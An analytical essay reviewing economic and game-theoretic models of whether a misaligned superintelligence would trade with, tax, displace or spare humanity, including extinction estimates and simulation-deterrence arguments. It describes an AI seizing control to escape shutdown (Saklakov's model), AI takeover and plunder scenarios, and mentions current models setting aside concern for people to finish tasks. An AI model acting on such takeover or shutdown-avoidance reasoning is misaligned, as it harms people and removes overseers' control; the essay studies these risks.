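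In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes a detailed case that trade and mutual dependence would restrain many superintelligent AIs whose goals differ from ours. He grants that the AI gives human welfare no weight, seeks resources and is far stronger than humanity. He argues that catastrophe still doesn't follow, because the AI will look for the most efficient way to get those resources, and that may not involve ruining the people who produce them.

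### Trade or theft

In Thompson's basic game, an AI that wants to make paperclips needs zinc, and people own the zinc. The AI can buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can put up with the loss or pay to punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI gets the most from theft without punishment (S), less from trade (E), and the least from theft with punishment (−P):

S > E > −P.

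People lose H if they put up with the theft and C if they punish it, so they will punish it only if C is smaller than H. The AI can work this out before it acts. If people would lose 10 from the theft and 4 from punishing it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI steals the zinc.

A superintelligence could probably evade any punishment that people devised. Thompson accepts this and asks how people would fare in three weaker positions.

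In the best of these, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move between them. If the local AI takes everything, people will take their labour to a rival that takes less. The AI may therefore prefer to skim, leaving people just enough that they stay. Let S now be what it gets by taking everything once, s what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and T what it gets in each period by skimming. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one, so that if δ is 0.9, a unit next period is worth 0.9 units now. Skimming for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which equals T/(1 − δ). The AI will skim if

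T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, so a patient enough AI will always skim. But people also need to be able to leave for a rival AI that will treat them better, and Thompson acknowledges that the AIs might collude. The rivals may also not last. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect one AI eventually to dominate the others. Software can copy itself onto all the hardware it controls, and an AI with a small lead can use it to improve itself faster.

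If a single AI rules everyone, people have nowhere else to go. For this case, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's explanation of why a secure ruler behaves better than a passing bandit. A ruler who expects to stay for years loses revenue if his subjects stop planting, so he taxes them but leaves them enough to keep working. An all-powerful AI would have the same interest in human output. It would tax people under the same condition as before, where T is now its tax revenue and s is the little it could take from people who no longer had a reason to work.

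Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against proposals to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals. Such an AI might be less likely to resist shutdown, but if it were powerful, it would also be more likely to plunder people instead of taxing them. Survival under a machine that taxes people would still be bleak. Thompson admits that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient slave-owner provides food and healthcare whenever the extra output covers their cost.

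In the worst case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, so it has no interest in their future output. Thompson borrows here from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for people to deliver. It will do so when βE is at least I, where E is the value of the zinc to the AI, I is the value of ignoring people and working on something else, and β is the weight it gives to a delayed delivery. With E at 10 and I at 8, for example, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI ignores people, who survive but stay poor.

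This last argument is the least convincing of the three, because Thompson's model doesn't allow the AI to threaten anyone. An AI that can wait for people to deliver zinc could also order them to produce it and wait to see whether they obeyed. It would still have a reason to keep them alive, but they would lose the bargaining power they have in the model.

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions: people can't credibly punish the AI, they have no exit, and the AI is short-sighted. If he is right, the usual account of a powerful and misaligned AI omits most of the conditions for that outcome.

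### When the land is worth more without the people

A simple example, with numbers that are not Thompson's, shows how much depends on whether keeping people is worthwhile for the AI. Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) units per period when the AI takes a share t, because they work less as it takes more. The AI's revenue is then 100t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. People then produce 50 units and hand over 25. The AI could instead let people produce 100 units untaxed and then seize everything, but it would get nothing afterwards because nobody would work. If the AI values each period at δ times the one before, receiving 25 units every period is worth 25/(1 − δ), which is more than 100 only if δ is above 0.75. An AI that values the next period at more than three quarters of this one will therefore tax people instead of seizing everything.

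Now suppose the AI could earn 30 units per period by clearing people off the land and using it for solar panels and automated factories. Since 30 is more than 25, it does better without people however patient it is, and it can seize the 100 units as well. Patience used to protect people, but now it gives the AI more reason to remove them, because a more patient AI cares more about the 5 units it would lose in every future period by sparing them. Even a lower return from the land would weaken the protection. At 20 units, the AI would spare people only if δ were at least 75/80, or about 0.94, and at 25 units, no amount of patience would be enough.

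Thompson's model assumes that the AI always gets less after plundering people than it would have got by taxing them. This was reasonable for medieval kings, who couldn't farm without peasants. But the main reason to fear an indifferent superintelligence is that it might be able to do without us, which Thompson assumes it can't. He needs to add a fourth condition to his three, that people's land, energy and materials are worth more to the AI without people than with them. If this condition holds, the AI's patience no longer protects people.

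He comes close to admitting this in his conclusion, where he considers a self-sufficient AI. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal but might harm people through side effects such as pollution, and that people could bribe it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them. It might also want their land even if it had no use for their labour.

The objection has a limit, because humanity would survive if the AI found even a few people worth keeping. It might replace nearly all human workers but keep a few thousand for a job its machines did badly, leaving humanity reduced and powerless. It would have an economic reason to drive us extinct only if it gained by replacing every group of people. That condition is hard to meet for an AI that has only just overtaken us, but much easier for one that can design and build whatever workers it likes.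 An AI would keep people at a loss only if it had some concern for them.

Patience can also hurt people before an AI has taken control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns a fixed reward at each step but might be shut down. Seizing control brings a one-time loss, but in the model it always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. If the AI values the next step at 0.99 of this one and has a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, obedience is worth about 50 steps' reward. Seizing control is worth about 99, minus the loss, so the AI does better by seizing control if the loss is below about 49. If it values the next step at only 0.9, obedience is worth slightly more even if seizing control brings no loss.

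Thompson and Saklakov reach opposite conclusions about patience because Thompson's AI is already beyond human control, whereas Saklakov's is deciding whether to escape it. A patient AI could first seize control and then tax people. That would permanently disempower them without killing them all, as long as they were still worth taxing.

### Comparative advantage and the fate of horses

Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell, even to a machine that does everything better. Thompson makes this point in a footnote. The argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job, not on who does it better.

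Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or repair 10 machines, while a person can design one chip or repair one machine. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for every repair, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades five designs for each repair, it keeps five more designs than if it had done the repair itself, and the person gets five designs instead of the one they could have made in that time. Both would still gain if the AI became a thousand times better at designing chips.

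But this calculation leaves out the cost of feeding the person, so it doesn't show that their wages would cover it. Suppose a person can make eight repairs a day, and the land that feeds them could instead power robots that make 50. The person still gives up less for each repair than the AI does, but the AI gets 42 more repairs a day by taking the land. The usual textbook examples of trade between countries leave out this possibility because they assume neither country can take the other's land.

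Horses lost much of their place in the economy in this way. A horse could pull a cart as well in 1950 as in 1900, and there was surely some price at which it would still have been worth hiring. But tractors and lorries had pushed that price below the cost of feeding the horse, and the land that grew its oats could grow food for people instead. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. People kept many of those that remained because they liked riding or racing them.

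Unlike horses, people own things, so someone whose work is worthless can live on rent from land or income from shares. That would be enough to survive on, perhaps very comfortably, but only while the AI had a reason to respect human property, and comparative advantage doesn't provide one.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely heavily on comparative advantage but acknowledge that it can fail. They argue that an AI short of energy, which people also need, will have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI short of computer chips may prefer to hire people, who don't need chips to survive, and pay them with things it can produce easily, such as vaccine formulas. They suggest that a more powerful AI would be less likely to run short of energy, because it could build fusion reactors.

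However, a shortage of chips might not protect people for long. Chip factories need land, water and power, so an AI that wanted more chips would soon want more of those too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares showed with a mathematical model of resource-taking that even an AI with plentiful energy would not leave the Earth alone if it could still gain by using the planet. People would stay safe only if the AI were short of something that they help to provide and that it couldn't get more easily by displacing them.

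### A model in which people have no chance

Growiec and Prettner's paper on p(doom) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Thompson's. In their account of a fully automated economy, output comes from hardware and the thinking that directs it. Human thinking grows with the population, while machine thinking grows with the number of computers. As computers multiply, the human contribution becomes negligible, and output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines.

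They then consider an AI that has taken over and wants only some product that is useless to people, such as paperclips. It chooses how many to make over time to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C†) dt, subject to dK/dt = Y − C† − δK,

where C† is the output of paperclips, u is how much the AI values them, ρ is how much it discounts the future, and δ here is the rate at which machines wear out. Food, water and everything else people consume appear nowhere in the problem. Anything spent on them would leave less for paperclips or for new machines. Growiec and Prettner therefore set the probability of human survival to zero from the moment of takeover.

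This account of automation is a good reason to doubt that people would stay worth taxing forever. But the zero is an assumption, not a result of the equations. They imply that the AI will not provide for people, but not that it could immediately take everything people use to provide for themselves. An AI that had just taken over might still need people to run mines and power stations while it built machines to replace them. Thompson's model could describe those years, and Growiec and Prettner's model the years that follow, in which case trade would delay extinction without preventing it.

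They also give a formula for the overall risk:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an initially aligned AI fails to correct its goals when circumstances change. If all four are one half, the probability of doom is about 19%. The formula counts every misaligned takeover as doom. Thompson would object that a misaligned ruler might keep people alive, but Growiec and Prettner also count permanent disempowerment as doom, so their total would include an AI that taxed people forever. The probability of *extinction* is that total multiplied by the chance that such an AI would kill everyone, and the two papers disagree about that chance.

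### Dependence that wears off

Even an AI with no use for the goods people produce might need people to repair it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model of natural selection to show how this need could favour AI systems that help people, even if the systems don't plan this or care about anyone. AI systems of the same family share software and data centres, so a single fault can disable many of them at once, and people can then restore them. If people mostly restore the systems that have been helpful, families that spend some of their resources on helping people can grow faster in the long run, even though helping slows their growth in ordinary times.

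Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, an AI that can't restore itself at all can't drive the human population towards zero. As people become scarce, so do repairs, and each new fault destroys more of the AI population. The harm to people then falls and they recover, much as rabbits recover when foxes have eaten too many of them and begin to starve.

This protection weakens as the AI learns to repair itself. If faults occur in 2% of generations and helping people reduces a system's normal growth by 10%, natural selection stops favouring any help once the AI's own repair capacity is about a fifth of what people provide (0.02 ÷ (0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.20), even if people reward helpful systems with perfect accuracy. In one set of 1,000 simulations with an AI that could repair itself, people reached a path of lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The runs differed only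 in the timing of the faults.

The proof for a fully dependent AI is less reassuring than it sounds. In the model, a human population can recover from any size above zero, but a real one would probably die out if only a few dozen people were left. A superintelligence could also plan ahead, which natural selection can't do, and build robots to do its repairs before it did anything that endangered people.

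People may also come to depend on AI faster than AI stops depending on them. They can't credibly threaten to stop repairing data centres if those data centres run their farms and hospitals. Growiec and Prettner list the sudden failure of a ruling AI as one route to catastrophe, because people might no longer know how to run the economy without it.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

Salib and Goldstein think the law could make peace more profitable for both sides. AI systems are currently property, so a company that finds one has the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, with the state's backing. This gives the AI a reason to attack first, and people a reason to attack before it does. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both hold back and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does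 better by attacking no matter what the other does. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if they had held back.

Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue. But an attack would also end the trading. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, an AI would gain more from 1,667 trades than from attacking.

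Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But more trades aren't always enough. If an AI values each trade at 0.999 of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trading is better only if the series is worth more than 5,000, which requires a weight above 0.9994. This is less demanding than it looks when trades are frequent. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year at more than about 80% of this one.

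A bigger problem is that attacking earns a fixed sum in this model, while trade keeps producing value indefinitely. An AI that won a war could presumably keep producing things too. If it could earn more than 3 per round alone with the captured resources, trade would never earn it more than attacking. Thompson's model has the same weakness.

Even if trade is more profitable than conflict, the two sides might still fight. This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other side cooperates, but attacking is best if the other side is about to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would help here as well, because it would signal that people meant to cooperate. They point to research on human conflict, such as a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. The analogy with AI is imperfect,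 since neither community could have exterminated the other with little harm to itself and then used machines to do all the work.

They intend their proposal for AI of moderate power, which would face real risks in a war, not as protection against every superintelligence. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI systems considered for rights are strong enough to win easily and have no use for trade. An AI of moderate power might also use its earnings to become that strong. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, and would make any other rights depend on good conduct. If these limits worked, they could make people less likely to face an AI with no reason to trade with them.

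### Coexistence between unequal powers

The broader game-theoretic case for peace is that fighting is wasteful. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more than that. The 20% that war would have destroyed makes such a split possible. People could make war more wasteful by preparing to respond to an attack by destroying resources that the AI wanted.

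Bargaining would protect people much less if the AI were far stronger than they were. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of all resources by fighting, so it would never agree to leave people more than about 2%. That might still keep a great many people alive. But if the AI later became strong enough to have a 99.99% chance of winning while destroying only 0.01% of resources, it would have no reason to leave them more than about 0.02%, and nobody could hold it to the earlier bargain.

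*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that negotiation depends on a balance of power. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more hopeful about cooperation in principle. It describes a stable arrangement in which each side tries to promote the other's good, but finds that current AI development meets none of the three conditions for this: developers can't read an AI's goals, the AI has no reason to think people are trying to promote its welfare, and it has no recourse if they break their word. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues blame how developers train AI. A system that learns to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback may become extremely good at tasks without learning to deal with others who adapt to its actions.

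Many strong creatures leave weak ones alone. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, swim away from jellyfish instead of exterminating them, and rarely think about plankton. Some people infer that an AI with different goals would most likely cooperate with, avoid or ignore us. They argue that greater ability needn't change this, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing.

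But if all these options eventually require almost no effort or resources, the AI will choose between them by what it stands to gain, and displacing people is the only one that gives it their land. Plankton are also a poor comparison because, unlike people, they don't live on the best farmland or control the power stations. Counting the species that people have left alone is misleading when people have wiped out so many others. Still, these examples show that a large difference in power needn't end in extinction.

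*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes AI as more like an invasive species than a predator, because companies design it to do the work that people do now. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses its food, but an invasive species doesn't need the native species it displaces, because it lives in the same way and uses the same resources. The better companies succeed, the less an AI will need from people, and the less it will lose by taking their place.

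## Whether slight concern for people would be enough to spare them

An AI that did not care about people at all would keep them alive only as long as they were useful. But an AI that learned from human writing and human feedback might care about people a little, and that could be enough if sparing them meant giving up almost nothing. This would guarantee human survival only if every possible superintelligence cared that much.

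### What it would cost to spare people

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R, so it catches the light that falls on an area of πR². By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth therefore receives this share of the Sun's output:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for that light and lose less than a billionth of its energy.

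Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts. Eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, which is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more energy, but still far less than the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

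An AI that meant to spread beyond the solar system would lose more from delay than from leaving Earth its sunlight. Its machines would start on Earth, so keeping the planet habitable would slow its industry, and meanwhile the expansion of the universe would carry galaxies out of its reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach, or about one in five billion of those now reachable. If alien civilisations were also expanding towards us, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be up to one part in a hundred million per year.

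Christiano guesses that sparing people would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. By Ord's figure, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of the universe it could reach, which is a quarter of a galaxy, or roughly 25 billion stars. Slight concern for people is much more likely to be enough to spare them if the AI weighs this loss as a share of the total than if it weighs it as a number of stars.

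People who stayed alive might also build a rival superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Christiano replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious inconvenience from people below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter estimated that several superintelligent guards for every person would not take much more resources than feeding that person. These estimates are plausible for an AI that has already won, but they are weak evidence about one that is still fighting for control.

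### Christiano and Soares on a trace of kindness

Soares had written his post to explain why a *completely* indifferent AI would kill everyone. He agreed that an AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them, but thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people was almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Christiano complained that this skipped the most important question. He estimated that an AI would gain only between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing people, so even a very faint preference about whether people lived would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would probably spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He couldn't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that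 would justify being confident that an AI would care less than this.

Soares conceded that an AI might well care slightly about something *like* people, but he expected it to build an improved substitute for them. He compared this to humans who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He also said he couldn't rule out with high confidence that humanity would get a small future somewhere, perhaps on an asteroid the AI had turned into a computer.

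They continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). In the post, human space travellers meet the servants of an alien ant queen, who would like to kill them for their resources. The travellers ask whether all sentient life naturally respects other sentient life. "No," the servants reply, "that's a you thing." Soares argued that concern for strangers is a human value, and that an AI won't have it unless somebody works out how to put it there.

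Christiano accepted that an AI wouldn't automatically care about others, but disagreed that it would probably not care at all. By "kindness" he meant a willingness to spend some resources on giving weak creatures what they want, simply because they exist. He estimated that humans spend more than a millionth of their resources on this. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, so he found it strange to be 90% confident that AI would be less than a millionth as kind as humans. Humans developed kindness to powerless strangers without natural selection favoring it, and a tiny amount reduces reproductive success too little for selection to remove it. AI systems also learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating people well.

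He added that messy preferences make some kindness more likely. If a mind has 100 independent preferences and each has a 1% chance of being kind, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one is. But this depends on the 1% figure. If the chance for each preference were one in a million, the chance for the whole mind would be about one in 10,000.

Yudkowsky thinks an AI is very unlikely to care even slightly about people, because human kindness came from a string of accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived mostly among relatives, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano replied that if ten separate causes each made humans a little kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own. He was more impressed by the argument that evolution formed our motives mostly before we were very clever,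 whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever, which could remove kindness wherever it gets in the way of reward.

The behaviour of present models gives that worry some support. They seem to have much more than a trace of concern for people, but they have sometimes set it aside to finish a task. It is hard to say whether further training would eliminate this concern or leave it too weak to always outweigh other goals.

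Soares also doubted that kindness would take a form people could live with. An AI might grant everyone's wishes literally, so that only the most careful people survived. He said he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but not if the same $5 could raise them up and teach them the meaning of friendship. Christiano thought this was a misleading picture of helping, because most people trying to help another creature would notice if it hated the help and would try something else.

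By the end, Soares had moved slightly, allowing at least a one in a thousand chance that an arbitrary misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them in some direction it preferred. That is still far from Christiano's view that it's unreasonable to put the chance of an AI caring a little as low as 10%. Christiano has the stronger argument about whether we can be nearly certain that an AI wouldn't care, because nobody has shown that kindness is so rare. But the existence of one kind species doesn't show that every superintelligence would be kind, and he didn't claim that it does.

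### Why a low price is not a reason to pay

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2024 to answer people who thought that even an uncaring superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He observed that 4.5 parts in ten billion of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but this doesn't mean he will. If he gave $77 to every possible cause, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and there are many more than that.

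Yudkowsky's argument is a sound reply to the people he was answering. An AI that doesn't care about us at all won't spare us, however few resources that would take. But the argument doesn't refute Christiano, who assumes that the AI cares slightly and asks how much that would help us. The answer depends on how the AI weighs its concern for people against its other goals.

Suppose an AI spends a share x of its resources on its own projects and a share y on people, where x + y = 1. It gives people a weight w of one in a billion. If each extra unit of resources matters less to it the more it has already spent on the same thing, it might try to maximise

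(1 − w) ln x + w ln y.

The best choice is then y = w, so the AI spends a billionth of its resources on people, about twice the cost of the sunlight. But if every unit is worth as much as the last, it might instead try to maximise

(1 − w)x + wy.

The best choice is now y = 0 unless w is above one half. The same slight concern for people can therefore lead one kind of AI to protect them but have no effect on what another kind does.

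A commenter made a similar objection to Greenblatt in the forum discussion of his notes on AI takeover. The commenter argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their shopping budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer that people survive but prefer another galaxy more. Greenblatt replied that he would count an AI as caring slightly only if it was willing to give up a little in the decisions it actually faced. He said humans often care in this way, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The commenter thought this was a good description of humans but a poor one of reinforcement-learning AI systems in general.

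Concern for people could also work more like a rule. A commenter on Soares's earlier post suggested that AI might learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of creatures that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't want to create people if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of those it found. This would protect people better than giving their lives a small weight, because the AI wouldn't be comparing their lives with the value of galaxies. But the rule would have to survive as the AI redesigned itself and built successors.

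### What a slightly caring AI might preserve

An AI that cared slightly about people would try to satisfy that concern with as few resources as possible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth. An intermediate option would be to boil the oceans but keep people in shelters.

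If the AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve, the species would survive, but nearly everyone would have died. If it kept only software copies of people, the species would be biologically extinct, although Greenblatt does not count someone as dead if they agreed to the copying or would have agreed on reflection. An AI that cared about each living person would have a reason to save them all, but one that only wanted humans to exist could satisfy that goal with a small colony or with descendants it had altered to suit itself.

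In another story in "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with puppet shows by "vaguely human-shaped mockeries". The shows satisfy drives the AI acquired in training, but nobody is there to watch them. This AI cares about something that resembles people, and during training that might have looked just like caring about people.

If a faint preference for sparing people could decide what happens to the Earth, other faint preferences could too. The commenter who wrote about peaches suggested that an AI might slightly want to make the Earth beautiful or to cure cancer, in ways that would kill everyone. Christiano had also recognised that an AI might slightly want people to die, or might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. We should expect training to produce more preferences about people than about most things,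 since people are its main subject, but some of those preferences may be unfriendly.

### Deaths during a struggle for control

The usual figure for what an AI would give up by sparing people assumes that it has the whole Sun at its disposal and no rivals. Earlier on, sparing them could set it back far more. Suppose two AIs are racing to build up their industry, and each can double it every month. If one stops for a month to protect people, it will have half as much industry as the other. That could lose it the race, whereas the same delay would set back an AI with no rivals by only about one part in 60 billion.

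Christiano therefore thought that a conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also worried that an AI too weak to be sure of controlling people without killing them might threaten mass killing and then carry out the threat. He considered both scenarios more likely than an AI killing people for their resources out of pure indifference.

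The same reasoning applies to a single AI that hasn't yet won. If sparing people would raise its risk of defeat by one in a million, its expected loss would be a millionth of everything it hopes to gain. That is a thousand times more than an AI would give up for people if it valued them at a billionth of that total. To accept even a 0.1% higher risk of defeat, it would have to value them at a thousandth.

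In his notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then living would die, and there would be a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, but he explains how he reached these estimates.

He first estimates an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them for it. He then estimates about a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be in an industrial race that they can't agree to slow down, or might never act on such a minor goal. For comparison, a billionth of a $100 billion budget is $100, and few large companies handle their $100 goals very well. Together, his estimates give about a 70% chance that a small motive is present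 and sufficient (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68).

Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth over a thousandth of the AIs' resources, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something just as bad to them, and 5% for the takeover itself, for a total of about 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths come to about half of humanity (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

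The most important estimate is the 85% chance that an AI would care about people even a little. One reader, replying on Redwood's website, put that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, there would be only a 12% chance that an AI had a small motive to spare people and that the motive was enough. Greenblatt himself says an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep people alive would kill them all, so extinction would then be the most likely result of a takeover.

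Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In the comments on Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that a takeover that deadly would kill everyone. He later edited the 50% down to perhaps 20%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees about the spread of outcomes and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. One reason to expect this is that if an AI had killed half of humanity, the other half would have a strong reason to fight back, which might lead it to kill them too.

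These numbers are too rough for us to tell whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is nearer 10% or 60%. But they show that anyone who calls extinction nearly certain must be confident both that an AI would have no effective concern for people and that nobody else would give it a reason to spare them.

### Sparing people in case the world is a simulation

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might spare them as a precaution, in case it was in a simulation whose makers were testing how it treated people. Matolcsi traces this idea to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture". *Message to Any Future AI* is an open letter meant to make future machines suspect that somebody is testing their benevolence.

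In Matolcsi's more concrete version, people who had aligned a superintelligence and settled much of the universe could create many simulated civilisations on the verge of building AI. The simulations would be realistic enough to fool an AI that had only just become able to take over the world. If a simulated AI took over, the simulators would watch what it did.

To pass the test, the AI would have to prevent anyone from building dangerous rivals, avoid harming people, and alter its own code so that it would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in a simulation. The simulators would then reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that failed could expect at best to go on running on a server. An AI in the real world wouldn't know whether it was in a simulation, and might decide that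 giving up one planet was worth a good chance of getting ten.

The bargain works rather like insurance, with civilisations that control their AI paying for the safety of those that don't. Let q be the share of civilisations like ours that succeed, and let T be the total number of planets that each of these gives to well-behaved simulated AIs. If an AI wants as many planets as possible on average, sparing people is worth one planet to it when

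qT > 1 − q.

Each successful civilisation has to give away more than one planet if half of all civilisations succeed, and more than 99 if only 1% do, which is still very little for a civilisation that owns galaxies. Delay makes the required amount much larger. If an AI has to give up one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe to spare people, and only 1% of civilisations succeed, each successful one has to give away about a millionth of everything it owns.

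Soares objected that success might be far less common than 1%. If it depends on 75 coin tosses all going our way, about one world in 4 × 10²² succeeds, and the survivors could hardly buy the failed worlds a single star with everything they had. Matolcsi didn't believe our chances were so poor. He also argued that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, including more careful ones, not just those that had already made our mistakes.

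Yudkowsky and Soares raise further objections in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another online supplement to their book. They mainly address AI companies that hope to confuse an AI by training it in one simulation after another. They argue that the AI would recognize the real world, which is vast and contains a full explanation of how the AI came to exist. If a superintelligence made a trade on the stock market, a simulation would also have to fake a billion intelligent human responses to it. Their objections are convincing against today's companies but less so against Matolcsi's simulators, who would have galaxies of computers and superintelligent help.

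Their other objection applies to any simulation. An AI that suspects it is being watched has no particular reason to think the watchers want people to live. They might want it to kill people. Matolcsi replies that descendants of a species like ours would have an unusually good reason to recreate this moment in history, and would probably be on our side. This makes friendly simulators somewhat more likely than hostile ones, but an AI would still have little idea how likely either is.

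Matolcsi lists several other ways the plan could fail. The AI might dismiss the idea as fanciful. Its goal might be so horrible that no decent civilisation would give it ten planets for that purpose. Or it might be in such a hurry to seize power that it used weapons of mass destruction first. For the argument to guarantee survival, every superintelligence would have to take it seriously, want something the simulators could give, expect them to favour people, and commit itself before it learned enough to change its mind. Matolcsi thinks only that the argument is a strong case against putting the chance that AI kills literally everyone above 80%.

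### Other civilisations and other AIs

An AI might also worry about powerful beings in its own universe. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that advanced civilisations, superintelligences or simulators may already exist, and that their preferences or agreements may set norms for everyone else. He calls these beings the "cosmic host" and argues that we have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect their norms. If those norms forbade newcomers from exterminating the species that made them, an AI that wanted to be in good standing with the host would have a reason to spare us.

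Nobody knows whether such a host exists or what its norms would be. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on Bostrom's proposal, notes that an AI aligned in Bostrom's sense would not only preserve human values. The norms might therefore require an AI to give up some human interests for the sake of others. They would guarantee our survival only if they forbade human extinction and every superintelligence expected severe consequences for breaking them.

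Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that distant superintelligences would care about any of this. They expect technology to have limits that a superintelligence would soon reach, so AIs that met among the stars would be fairly evenly matched. Such AIs would deal with each other because they could verify that they would benefit, even if one of them had killed its makers. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens a billion years later, but that would revive people after extinction, not prevent it.

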